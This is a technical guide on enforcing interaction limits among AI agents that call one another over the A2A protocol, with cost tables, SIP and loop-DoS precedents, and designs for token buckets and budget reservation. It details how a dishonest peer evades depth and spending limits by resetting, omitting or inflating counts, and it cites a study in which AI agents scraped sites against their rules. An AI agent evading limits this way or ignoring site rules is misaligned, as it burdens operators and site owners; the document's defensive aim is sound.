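# Enforcing interaction limits on AI agents that misreport or ignore them

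## What interaction limits are and why agents count for one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as which tool to run, which file to read, or which other agent to ask for help. When agents hand work to one another, the work can multiply or loop between them. To prevent this, each agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it, sets interaction limits. These limits cap how far a piece of work may travel from agent to agent, how much work one party may cause, and how many new tasks a single task may create. Keeping track of these amounts is routine inside one company's system, but it is harder when the agents belong to different operators, because each operator then depends on numbers that someone else's software wrote.

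### How a task travels

One open standard for such calls is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). More than 150 organisations back it, according to the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), though not all of them necessarily use it. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommended the protocol to other developers but wrote that its usage was still low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still ran on a single machine. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that 5 of 22 AI firms were using it in November. The protocol makes long chains across many operators possible, but they are probably still uncommon.

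To begin a call, the calling agent (the client) reads the receiving agent's card, a public file at a fixed path on that agent's web domain. The card lists the receiving agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts calls and the credentials it requires. The client then sends a message with its request. The receiving agent (the server) can answer at once with a message. For longer work, it opens a task, gives the task an ID and reports its state: submitted, working, perhaps waiting for input, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The server returns the result as an artifact, such as a document or a table of data.

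The receiving agent can also act as a client. Suppose a travel planner is asked to organise a conference trip. It books the hotel itself and passes the flights to a specialist agent at another company, which passes a question about visas to a third agent. Each handover between agents is a hop, and the first task, which no earlier agent request caused, is the root task. A peer is another operator's agent that sends work to one's own agent or takes work from it. Peers can add hops without asking anyone upstream, and *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), a since-expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, assumes that any peer may delegate further without going through the agent that started the work.

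So the planner has a record of calling the flight specialist but not of the visa agent, and the visa agent has no record of the planner. A2A's designers intended this. In Ghumare's account, the called agent is opaque to the client, which gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but never the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Some operators need this opacity. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, chose A2A partly because a customer might want to plug in an agent whose source code Eon would never see. They write in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that one can only call a stranger's agent, not import it.

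The planner also learns little by asking agents further down the chain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server to show a client only the tasks that the client has permission to see, and the planner has no permissions on the visa agent's server. Logs tend to stop where one operator's system ends. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare reports builders' complaints that a request can cross several layers, each with its own instrumentation. Reconstructing the whole chain would require records from every operator on it.

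### Depth, volume and fan-out

Depth is the number of hops between the root task and the current one. The visa question in the travel example is at depth 2. A limit on depth prevents endless loops. Without one, agent A might ask B, B might ask C, and C, which cannot tell where the question started, might ask A because A advertises the right skill. Each server in the loop gives the task a new ID, so every server treats it as new work, and the loop continues until an operator notices or a budget runs out.

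Volume is the amount of work that a peer causes in a given time. An operator can measure it in requests, in money, or in tokens, the units of text that language models process and that their providers bill for. A limit on volume prevents runaway cost, which can occur even without a long chain, because a peer that never goes past depth 1 can still send 10,000 requests in an hour.

Fan-out is the number of further tasks an agent creates from one task. Too much of it can overload a system. If one request splits into 50 tasks and each of those splits into 50 more, 2,500 tasks arrive at nearly the same moment after only two hops.

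The effects multiply. Suppose each task creates 3 more, the limit is 4 hops below the root task, and each task costs 5 cents to run, whichever agent runs it. An agent with a task at depth 4 does the work itself and creates no more tasks.

| Depth | Tasks at this depth | Cost at this depth | Total tasks so far | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root task) | 1 | $0.05 | 1 | $0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | $0.15 | 4 | $0.20 |
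| 2 | 9 | $0.45 | 13 | $0.65 |
| 3 | 27 | $1.35 | 40 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 81 | $4.05 | 121 | $6.05 |

If every agent is honest, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 tasks, or $6.05. In general, a fan-out of b and a depth limit of d allow (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1) tasks, for any b above 1. The last level accounts for two thirds of the cost, so small slips in the depth limit are expensive. One more hop brings the total to 364 tasks and $18.20, and a limit of 10 hops would allow 88,573 tasks, at $4,428.65. Raising the fan-out from 3 to 4, with the limit still at 4 hops, increases the total almost as much as one extra hop does, to 341 tasks and $17.05. Neither limit affects how many chains begin. An operator whose users start 1,000 root tasks in a day causes $6,050 of work even if every agent stays within its depth and fan-out limits, so volume needs its own maximum.

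### Why the count travels inside the message

An operator can count a good deal without help. Every message passes its boundary, the point where its own system accepts or sends messages and can refuse them. There, the operator can count the requests a peer sent this hour and measure the resources used to serve them. It can also count the tasks its own agent creates.

Depth depends on earlier hops, which took place on other people's machines. The visa agent has direct contact only with the caller that sent its request, and the connection and credentials would look the same whether that caller was first in the line or fortieth.

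The earlier agents therefore have to pass the number along, usually with an in-band counter, which is a count inside the message. The root task has the count 0. An agent that holds a task with count n writes n + 1 on every task it creates, and in the example above an agent refuses any message with a count over 4. Internet routers do much the same with the time-to-live number in each packet. Every router lowers the number by one and drops the packet if it reaches zero. Among agent frameworks, Solace Agent Mesh keeps this kind of count in its callDepth field.

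This requires only one small number, with no central register and no contact between agents that are not neighbours. But an agent at depth 4 relies on four separate additions, and only the last was made by a peer it deals with directly. Its operator may never learn who made the other three.

### What A2A has in place of a depth field

The core of A2A has no such counter. The specification gives a task six fields: an ID, a context ID, a status, artifacts, a message history, and metadata. Google Cloud's *Task*, a developer reference, lists the same six. A message has its own ID, a sender role, content, metadata, a list of the protocol extensions in use, and references to tasks and contexts. None of these fields, nor those of the request around the message, records a hop or a depth. (The historyLength setting limits how many past messages a server returns.) Yet the specification plainly allows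 for chains of agents, since it has rules for an agent that needs permission for an action and passes the question up to its client, which may pass it up to its own client.

Some existing fields come close. The task ID is the weakest candidate, because only the server can create one for a new task. Each hop starts with a new ID, and the visa agent does not recognize the planner's.

The context ID groups related tasks and messages, and in principle it could stay the same down a whole chain, but nothing requires that. A server may accept a context ID from a client or refuse the request, and clients should not send one they created unless they understand how the server will process it. The A2A library for Go, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), includes a function that generates random context IDs. Eon's engineers put the application, user and session in the field because A2A has no standard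 place for the identity of the person asking. They add that this works because Eon owns both ends. Even a context ID that stayed the same at every hop would show only which conversation a task belongs to, not how far down the chain it is.

A message can also list the IDs of related tasks, which an agent could use to name a task's ancestors. The sender writes this list too, and the receiver has no general right to look up the tasks on the servers that hold them.

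A depth count could still go in metadata, a free-form map of keys and values in which two operators can put whatever they agree on. The formal way to agree is through an extension, a published addition to the protocol identified by a web address. As an example of data outside the core protocol, Google's *A2A Extensions* cites latency, for which Twilio, a communications company, built an extension. A depth count would also have to be added through an extension.

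An agent can mark an extension as required on its card, and it must then return an error to any client that does not declare support. An agent should ignore optional extensions it does not support and carry on, and software in general should ignore fields it does not recognise. This helps compatibility but is a problem for a safety count, because an agent can follow the specification fully and still drop the count. Marking the extension as required only ensures that clients declare support, and a client that does so can still write 1 where it should have written 4.

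### Four kinds of peer

A wrong or missing count can come from quite different peers, and a remedy that works on one may do nothing about another.

Some peers ignore the field because they run outdated software, and updating it fixes the problem. The operator means no harm and may not know the field exists. The agent does its part of the work, creates 3 more tasks and sends them on without a count, so the next agent cannot tell them from root tasks.

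A careless operator runs software that keeps a count but gets it wrong. A developer may have copied the number without adding 1, or a retry after a crash may restart the count from 0. These mistakes benefit nobody, and they can make the count too low or too high. A count that is too high causes good work to be refused.

A self-interested operator under-reports to save money. If its agent holds a task at depth 4, the limit requires the operator to do the whole job at its own expense. If it reports the depth of new tasks as 2 instead of 5, other operators will accept them and pay for the work. Where peers charge or ration by volume, it has the same reason to report fewer tasks or tokens than it caused. This operator wants the system to keep running, and it will weigh the savings against the chance and consequences of getting caught.

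An attacker wants to cause damage, such as a large bill for a rival or a service outage, so the loss of future business does little to deter it. It may work alone or collude with others. Two colluding peers can confirm each other's false numbers, which defeats any check that compares their reports.

The receiver often cannot tell these cases apart. A message with no count might start a genuine root task, come from an old library, or be a deliberate reset.

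### What hashes, authentication codes and signatures establish

Proposals for making counts harder to fake use a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share one, so someone with a trustworthy copy of a message's hash can check that the message is unchanged. But computing a hash requires no key, so anyone who alters a message can also compute a new hash to send with it. A hash sent with a message is therefore no evidence of who wrote it.

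A message authentication code is a short code that the sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the computation, and if the results match, the message came unaltered from someone who holds the key. Either side could have produced the code, so the receiver cannot use it to convince a third party that the sender wrote the message.

A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows anyone who checks it that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data. A2A already lets an operator sign its agent card, so that a client can detect a change to the address on it. Ghumare points out that a client that has verified the signature still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

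An agent can also sign a false count. If an agent at depth 4 signs a statement that it is at depth 2, the signature is still valid. The signature ties the claim to a key, so anyone who later files a complaint can cite it. The tool for checking whether the software counted correctly is remote attestation, which provides hardware-backed evidence of which software a machine is running.

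## How a peer defeats a counter

An in-band counter gives the right depth only if every agent on the chain adds 1 to it. A peer can break that rule in several ways, and most of them produce a message that looks normal to the next agent. Suppose the visa agent in the travel example receives this message (simplified):

```json
{
  "messageId": "m-17",
  "contextId": "c-42",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Does this traveller need a visa for Japan?" }],
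  "metadata": { "depth": 2 }
}
```

The operators on this chain have agreed among themselves on the `depth` entry and a limit of 4. The visa agent needs help from 3 other agents, so it should send each a message with a depth of 3. The table compares the correct message with what a faulty or dishonest agent might send.

| What the agent does | Correct message | Message it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the count | `"depth": 3` | no `depth` entry |
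| Resets the count | `"depth": 3` | `"depth": 1` |
| Forwards the count unchanged | `"depth": 3` | `"depth": 2` |
| Starts a new conversation | `"contextId": "c-77"`, the 21st request under that ID | no `contextId`, so the receiver counts a first request |
| Splits the work into many branches | 3 messages with `"depth": 3` | 100 messages with `"depth": 3` |
| Inflates the count | `"depth": 3` | `"depth": 5` |

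### Omitting the field

An agent can refuse any message that lacks a count, but A2A has no standard depth field, so the agent would refuse messages from most peers. If the agent instead treats such a message as a root task with a count of 0, any peer can reset a chain's count by leaving the count out of its message.

A peer can easily omit a counter by accident. Solace Agent Mesh sends `callDepth` in a list of names and values beside the message, and the names are case-sensitive. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes reading that list in the wrong case as the most common bug. Code that looks for `calldepth` finds nothing, and if the programmer chose 0 as the default, the agent restarts the count without an error.

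### Resetting the count

An agent resets the counter by treating the task it holds as a root task and writing 1 on every task it creates, whatever number it received. In the earlier example, where agents create 3 tasks from each task they hold and the limit is 4 hops, honest agents stop at 121 tasks, 81 of them at depth 4. If an agent holding one of those 81 tasks resets the counter, it starts a new tree of 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 extra tasks.

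| Tasks that reset the counter | Total tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | $6.05 |
| 1 of the 81 at depth 4 | 241 | $12.05 |
| All 81 at depth 4 | 9,841 | $492.05 |
| All 81, then all 6,561 at the ends of the new trees | 797,161 | $39,858.05 |

If even one task at the end of each new tree resets the counter, the work never stops, and each reset adds another $6.00. A lower depth limit makes each tree smaller but does not limit the number of trees. Omitting the counter is slightly worse than resetting it to 1, because the next agents start from 0 and get an extra level. One omission at depth 4 brings the total to 484 tasks, or $24.20.

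Solace's documentation describes a signature that protects a user's permissions, but none that protects callDepth. The component where a request enters the mesh signs a token with the user's identity and permissions, and each agent that handles the task verifies it. An older, unsigned field can also list permissions. Solace warns developers not to grant permissions from that field, because a compromised agent could forward the genuine token with an inflated list beside it. The delegating agent sets callDepth and the receiving agent checks it against its own limit, so a compromised agent could likewise evade the limit by forwarding the genuine token with a callDepth of 1.

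Moving callDepth into the token would not solve this, because the entry component signs the token once, before the first hop, and the depth has to change at every later hop. Permissions are easier to protect because they only need to stay the same or shrink, so a receiver can compare any later list with the signed original and drop whatever is new. But a receiver that has verified that the depth began at 0 still cannot tell whether it should now be 2 or 4.

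### Forwarding the count unchanged

An agent that copies the hop count without adding 1 hides a single hop. The damage depends on where in the tree this happens. At depth 4, the mistake allows 3 extra tasks. At the root, it lets the whole tree grow by one level, as if the limit were 5 hops.

Copying the count is much less dangerous than resetting it when two agents call each other in a loop. Suppose agent A adds 1 to the count and agent B copies it unchanged. The count still rises once per lap, so the loop ends after 8 hops instead of 4. If B resets the count, A receives a 1 every time and the loop never ends. Copying is just as bad only if every agent in the loop does it, which could happen if they all use the same faulty library.

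### Starting a new conversation

Some limits apply to a conversation instead of a chain. An operator might allow 20 requests in each conversation, identified by its context ID. A peer that has used up its 20 can leave the ID out of the next message. LangChain's *A2A JSON-RPC*, the documentation for an agent server, confirms that the server then creates a new context. The peer can therefore send 60 requests as three conversations of 20, each within the limit. The server cannot refuse all messages without a context ID, because honest peers also start conversations that way.

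Even honest agents can lose a count tied to the context ID. *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, by the integration company MuleSoft, describes how IDs are handled by brokers, which are agents that pass work to other agents. When a client calls Broker 1, Broker 1 creates a context ID and a task ID. When Broker 1 delegates to Broker 2, Broker 2 creates its own pair. Broker 1 records which IDs belong together, but the client never sees Broker 2's. A count tied to the context ID therefore doesn't carry over from one broker to the next. Broker 1 could copy the count across, since it knows both IDs, but Broker 2 would have to trust Broker 1 to report it correctly.

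When a MuleSoft broker receives the same context ID again, it continues the same conversations with the agents it calls. A client that omits its context ID would therefore probably cause the broker to start new conversations with those agents too. A count stored with a conversation's memory would also eventually disappear, because MuleSoft keeps that memory for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most.

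MuleSoft links the memory to an authenticated user, and a per-user count would persist when the context ID changes. But a peer might be able to open more accounts and use them as Sybil identities (many identities that one party controls).

### Splitting the work into branches

A peer can also cause a lot of work without falsifying any number. If one agent at depth 2 in the cost example creates 100 tasks instead of 3, each with a true depth of 3, the total rises from 121 tasks to 509, or $25.45. If every agent creates 10 tasks instead of 3, the total is 11,111 tasks, or $555.55, and in both cases no agent receives a count above 4.

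Internet telephony had this problem long before AI agents did. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls through servers called proxies, which forward each call request towards the recipient. The request includes a counter, Max-Forwards, which starts at a recommended 70 and falls by 1 at each proxy. A proxy can also fork a request by forwarding it to several addresses, for example to make someone's desk phone and mobile ring together.

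*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that uses forking but keeps the counts correct. The attacker sets up two accounts on each of two servers and makes every account forward requests to both accounts on the other server, so one request becomes 2, then 4, then 8. Max-Forwards eventually stops the process, but by then the servers have handled 2^71 − 1 requests, about 2.4 billion trillion.

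Developers tried the attack at an interoperability test, with more than two proxies and Max-Forwards at 20 or below. After a handful of messages, the proxies began flooding each other with messages. The developers let the test run for several hours and estimated it would have ended in just under 10 days. With Max-Forwards at the recommended value of 70, it would have taken 3 trillion years. A few proxies rebooted during the test and rejoined the attack.

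Sparks and colleagues' first remedy was loop detection. A proxy that forks a request must make sure that the request is not looping back through it. (Content delivery networks use a header called CDN-Loop for a similar purpose.) This cuts the two-server attack to 14 messages. However, an attacker with more accounts can build long routes that take many hops to repeat. If every account forks to all the accounts in the set, the number of requests grows as follows, even when every proxy checks for loops:

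| Accounts | Requests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 325 |
| 7 | 13,699 |
| 10 | 9,864,100 |

Ten accounts were not hard to get, since some services asked only for an email address.

The second remedy, Max-Breadth, is a number that limits how many branches of a request can be active at once. Its recommended starting value is 60, and each proxy divides the value it receives among the branches it creates. Two parallel branches might get 30 each. A proxy that receives a request with a Max-Breadth of 1 can still forward it to several addresses, but only one at a time.

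When a branch finishes, the proxy can give its share to a new branch. Max-Breadth therefore spreads an attack's traffic over a longer time without reducing the total, so operators have a better chance to notice and step in. Sparks and colleagues considered capping the total by letting each share be used only once, but they rejected this because it would have greatly reduced how far requests could travel and probably broken existing systems. Agent operators might reasonably choose differently, because they pay for every task, and 10,000 tasks cost just as much when spread over a week.

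Max-Breadth is itself an in-band number, so a peer can attack it. A proxy that receives a request without the field must add one, with a recommended value of 60, so a peer can restore the full allowance by removing the field. Each proxy also has its own maximum and must overwrite any higher value, so a dishonest peer can claim 60 at every hop but gains nothing by claiming 1,000.

### Inflating the count

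If the visa agent writes 5 instead of 3, the next agent refuses an honest task. An agent at depth 1 that does this to all 3 of its tasks removes 39 of the 121 tasks in the cost example. A peer that wants a job to fail could fail its own part, but its client would then know whom to blame. If the peer inflates the count instead, an honest agent refuses the task, and the peer can show that refusal to the client as an excuse. Writing 4 is harder to notice because the next agent accepts the task, but that agent cannot delegate any of it and may do the whole job badly.

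A receiver that accepts any high count protects itself against runaway work but makes this kind of sabotage easy. Solace's permissions involve a similar trade-off. A receiving agent drops unsigned permissions that go beyond the signed token, but it accepts a shorter unsigned list, so a compromised agent could remove permissions that the user has.

### Losing the count between systems

A chain can also leave the system that does the counting. Sparks and colleagues gave the example of a call that goes from a SIP network into the ordinary telephone network and back. If the gateways lose the request's history, neither Max-Forwards nor loop detection can stop a loop, and Max-Breadth cannot limit the number of messages at any one time.

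The same can happen with devices that connect two SIP networks and hide each side from the other. Developers may be tempted to have these devices remove the history and check for loops themselves, but if a loop includes two such devices, neither can detect it. An A2A agent similarly hides its work from its client. An agent that receives a task through A2A and passes it on by email would also lose the count, unless it copied the count into the email and the recipient knew what it meant.

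In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) showed how common such loops can be when the messages themselves have no hop count. They studied nine internet protocols, including DNS, which finds the address for a domain name, and NTP, which synchronises clocks. The time-to-live number in each packet does not prevent these loops, because each reply is a new packet with a new time-to-live. Two servers that answer each other's error messages with more error messages can therefore continue indefinitely. A single packet with a forged sender address can start the exchange, and CISPA, the German research centre where the three work, says in *Loop DoS* that not even the attacker can then stop it.

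To find servers with this weakness, Pan and colleagues sent test messages to known servers, grouped the replies by meaning, and worked out which pairs of servers would keep answering each other. They identified about 296,000 vulnerable servers, which could form billions of pairs. For DNS, NTP and the file transfer protocol TFTP, they tested a sample of pairs by relaying messages between them at a limited speed, and counted a loop as confirmed after more than 25 packets. The success rate was 95.2% for NTP, 84.5% for TFTP and 70.1% for DNS. Many of the DNS failures probably came from servers that were no longer reachable.

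A2A runs over web connections, so one packet with a forged address would not be enough to start a loop. But agents can loop without an attacker. If two agents each respond to a failed task by sending the other a new request, each request is a new task and restarts the count. Pan and colleagues also found that rate limits help only partly, because an attacker can restart a loop that a limit has stopped, and slow replies can keep a loop below the limit. Agents may take minutes over a task, so a loop between them could stay under an hourly limit and still cost money with every request.

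### How often operators ignore limits

Web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, provide some of the best evidence on how operators treat unenforced limits. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should not visit and to request that they wait between requests. A crawler that ignores the file can usually still load the pages.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the first large-scale controlled study of whether bots comply with robots.txt. They collected traffic from 36 websites over 40 days and analysed 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site, they tested different versions of the robots.txt file. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, the bots scored 0.618 when the file set a delay between requests, 0.314 when it restricted which parts of the site they could visit, and 0.261 when it prohibited all access.

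The first score probably overstates how many bots obeyed, because many already left long enough gaps between requests before the file asked them to. The same could happen with agents. A peer that sends 10 requests an hour satisfies a limit of 100 whether or not its software reads the limit, so its good record is weak evidence of what it would do on a busier day. Some bots never checked the file. Kim and colleagues also found signs of spoofing, where a bot uses another bot's name, so a named bot's record may include visits by impostors.

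Newer figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so benefits from concern about crawlers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe had reached pages that were off limits, according to PPC Land (2026). This last figure is a share of fetchers in one region, while the earlier ones are shares of requests, so the drop from 30% to about 15% does not show that compliance improved.

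Part of the disagreement is about whether the rule applies. TollBit counts every visit to a page that robots.txt forbids as a bypass. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page because a user asked a question, and Perplexity takes the same position. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. Agent operators could disagree similarly about resets. If a person approves the next step halfway down a chain, one operator might treat that as a new root task and reset the counter to 0, while another keeps counting. Neither would think it was cheating, so operators who agree on a counter also need to agree on what starts a new chain.

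These percentages do not apply to agents that call one another. A crawler's operator gains content by ignoring robots.txt and often has no relationship with the website. A peer agent usually has to present credentials, and its operator may want to keep working with the agents it calls. Runaway chains of calls can also cost that operator money.

An experiment with AI agents gives a more direct reason for caution. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) told agents built on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. When the prompt didn't mention rules, five of the six agents almost never complied with them, and the sixth, Grok, complied in 11% of cases. When the prompt linked to the rules, the GPT agent opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only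 14.2% of the sites. When the prompt contained the full text of the rules, the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents each complied on more than 70% of the sites.

Most of these failures seem to have been errors of interpretation. On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the terms of service prohibited scraping but robots.txt did not. When agents gave a reason for a violation, it was usually that robots.txt allowed the visit, and they disregarded the terms. Applying a depth limit is much simpler than interpreting a legal document, because it only requires adding 1 and comparing two numbers. Ordinary code can do that every time, so an operator should not leave the count to the language model.

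## Setting limits at one's own boundary

An operator can keep its own totals of the resources peers use and refuse work once those totals get too high. These limits don't rely on anything peers report, so a peer can't get around them by resetting or omitting its depth count.

### What an operator can measure

| Quantity | Where the operator measures it | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each authenticated peer | At the boundary, after checking credentials | 60 a minute |
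| Tasks running at once | In its own task list | 10 per peer |
| Tokens | In its model provider's usage figures | 200,000 an hour per peer |
| Time and money | On its own clock and bills | 5 minutes a task, $20 a day per peer |
| Outward calls made on a peer's behalf | At the boundary, on the way out | 3 per task |

A request count is only useful if the operator knows who sent the requests. Many operators put a gateway, a server that checks traffic before passing it on, in front of their agents. Kong's gateway applies limits per IP address unless the operator adds authentication, according to Kong's *Rate limit A2A traffic*. MuleSoft lets the operator choose what to count by, such as the authenticated user or the X-Forwarded-For header, which lists the addresses a request came through. A Rust library for A2A servers, documented in a2a_protocol_server's *Module rate_limit*, can also identify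 callers by that header. But callers can write the header themselves, so unless the operator's own proxy overwrites it, a caller could invent a new address for every request and get a full allowance each time.

A limit on simultaneous tasks matters when tasks are slow. If a peer sends 60 requests a minute and each takes 5 minutes, 300 tasks are soon running at once. KubeMQ's *Concurrency & Limits* describes an A2A gateway that caps simultaneous tasks, response size (at 10 MB) and timeouts. These caps apply to each receiving agent, so they protect it from overload but don't stop one busy peer from using all the task slots.

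An operator can count tokens exactly for the models it pays for. For example, MuleSoft's token limit for A2A can allow each authenticated user 10,000 tokens a minute. But not every gateway applies token limits to agent calls. *Rate Limits and Budgets*, in the AISIX gateway's documentation, warns that a token limit alone does not cap A2A calls and recommends limiting requests or simultaneous tasks instead.

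An operator controls fan-out mainly by limiting its own agent's outward calls. In the travel example, the flight specialist can record that the planner's task caused its call to the visa agent and count that call against the planner. It needs no information from the planner or the visa agent to do this.

### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is the token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits to send one request, unrelated to the units of text that models process. The operator chooses a burst size B and a rate r, and its software does the following:

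1. Give each peer a bucket that holds at most B permits, and start with it full.
2. Add permits at the rate r, and discard any that would not fit.
3. When a request arrives and the bucket holds at least one permit, remove one and admit the request.
4. If the bucket holds less than one permit, refuse the request and leave the bucket as it is.

The software can do step 2 without a timer by storing the number of permits and the time of the last update, then calculating the refill when the next request arrives.

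*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives an example of a bucket of 4 permits that gains one permit every 3 milliseconds. Packets arrive once a millisecond, and the bucket doesn't hold enough permits for the sixth.

| Arrival time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Permits after | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ (refused) |

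The token bucket admits at most B + rT requests in any period of length T. It holds at most B permits at the start of the period and gains at most rT more during it. Each admitted request uses one permit, and the number of permits can't fall below zero, so the peer can't use more than B + rT. This proof doesn't rely on any number supplied by the peer. In the example, B + rT is 4 + 5/3, or 5⅔, and the bucket admits 5 packets. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standard for reserving network capacity, requires the same bound to hold over all time periods.

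B determines how large a burst a peer can send. With r at 60 a minute and B at 60, a peer can send 60 requests at once and 120 within the first minute. With B at 1, requests have to arrive about a second apart, and an honest peer that sends 5 together will have 4 of them refused. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as 1 a second, so short bursts can cause errors. An operator can also require each request to pass two buckets, for example a small one for the peak rate and a larger one for the average.

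Some software counts requests in fixed windows instead. The Rust library's limiter is labeled a token bucket, but it restarts its count at set times on the clock. With its example setting of 100 requests per 60 seconds, a peer can send 100 at the end of one window and 100 at the start of the next, so 200 arrive within about 2 seconds. A true bucket with B at 100 and the same average rate would admit at most 103 in those 2 seconds.

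### Why a request limit needs a spending cap

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows about 3,600 tasks an hour. At 5 cents a task, a peer that never breaks the limit can cost $180 an hour, or $4,320 a day. A spending cap of $20 a day stops the same peer after 400 tasks, which it would reach in under 7 minutes at full speed.

The cap should be set in money rather than tasks, because 5 cents is only an average and a peer can choose expensive requests. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop under several agent frameworks with a budget of $0.0054. Frameworks that limited only the number of steps or turns overspent by up to 1,395% of the budget on the wordier models.

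Peers can cause such costs without being malicious. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, mostly from public bug reports on open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. Khan searched for failures, so the cases can't show how common they are.

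A $20 daily cap that resets at midnight has the same weakness as any fixed window, since a peer can spend $20 just before midnight and $20 just after. This is probably acceptable because the worst case is $40. A cap on each task is also worth having, so that one long task can't use up the day's budget. Anthropic similarly combines its rate limits with a monthly spending cap.

### Reserve the money before running the task

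An operator should handle each request in this order:

1. Authenticate the peer.
2. Reserve the most the task could cost.
3. Run the task.
4. Settle the bill, by charging the actual cost and returning the rest of the reservation.

Authentication comes first because the operator has to know whose budget a request counts against. Otherwise an attacker could send requests in another peer's name and use up that peer's budget. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, likewise puts authentication before rate limits, and both before the agent sees the request. Refusing a request at this stage uses almost no compute, because no model has run. AWS's *A2A protocol contract* specifies that a caller over the limit on Amazon's hosting service gets the standard web error 429, "too many requests".

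A simple check that some budget is left can't replace the reservation, because it fails when requests overlap. Suppose a peer has spent $19.90 of its $20 and sends 40 requests at once. The software checks each one before any of them has been billed, so 10 cents is left at every check and all 40 pass. The peer ends the day at $21.90. If the software reserves 5 cents for each request instead, the first 2 use up the budget and it refuses the other 38.

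Slow tasks cause larger overruns, even if no two requests arrive together. If a peer sends 60 requests a minute and each bill arrives 5 minutes after the task starts, the 400th bill, which brings the total to the $20 cap, arrives after nearly 12 minutes. By then the operator has accepted 700 tasks, or $35 of work.

Khan reproduced the problem with a real model. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each made one call that cost 23 units. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, the three calls passed the check and cost 69 units in total. Khan then added a lock so that only one agent at a time could check the budget and reserve its share, and no trial overspent. The runs were almost identical by design, so the results show that the fault is real but not how often it would occur in practice.

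The lock also blocked calls that would have fit within the budget. The program estimated each call at 31 units, so two reservations came to 62 and only one agent could run, although two calls would have used 46. Khan's default estimation method reserved 4 to 6 times what calls actually cost. An adaptive method reduced the median to 2.11 times. Exact token counts from the provider brought reservations close to the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. If an operator reserves 25 cents for each task that costs 5, a $20 budget allows at most 80 tasks at once, and the operator has to refuse the next task when only 20 cents are left, even though 4 more would fit.

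Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models for customers, manages its token quotas this way. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock deducts the input tokens and the maximum output when a request starts, adjusts the amount while the model runs, and returns any unused tokens. In one example, Bedrock deducts 36,000 tokens at the start and the request uses 9,000.

In another example, the customer sets a lower maximum output and Bedrock initially deducts only 5,250 tokens, but the request still uses 9,000 because each output token counts as 1 in the initial deduction and 5 in the final bill. The lower initial rate may be fine for a quota meant to share out capacity. For a spending cap, the operator should reserve at the full rate, which would be 10,250 tokens here.

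Even a careful reservation can be too small. Khan notes that providers bill for some models' hidden reasoning, which the usual output limit does not cover. An operator using such a model should also set the provider's limit on reasoning. The operator can also stop a task partway. On another Bedrock interface, described in AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, the model stops writing when the output quota runs out, and the customer gets the output written so far.

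When a crash interrupts a call, the budget should keep the full amount reserved for that call until the operator knows how much it actually used. Otherwise a peer that found a way to crash tasks could get that amount back each time. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that treats interrupted calls in a similar way. It keeps a call's status as "unknown" until there is evidence of what happened, and it neither assumes that the call never ran nor blindly repeats it.

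These limits assume a single budget record for each peer. If an operator runs its agent on five servers and each keeps its own $20 budget for a peer, the peer can spend $100. The servers need a shared record that lets only one of them reserve money at a time.

### Nested caps

A cap on each peer is not enough, because total spending can still grow with the number of peers. If 100 peers each have a cap of $20 a day, together they can spend $2,000 a day. The textbook chapter makes the same point about rates, where N senders that each obey a limit can together send at N times that limit.

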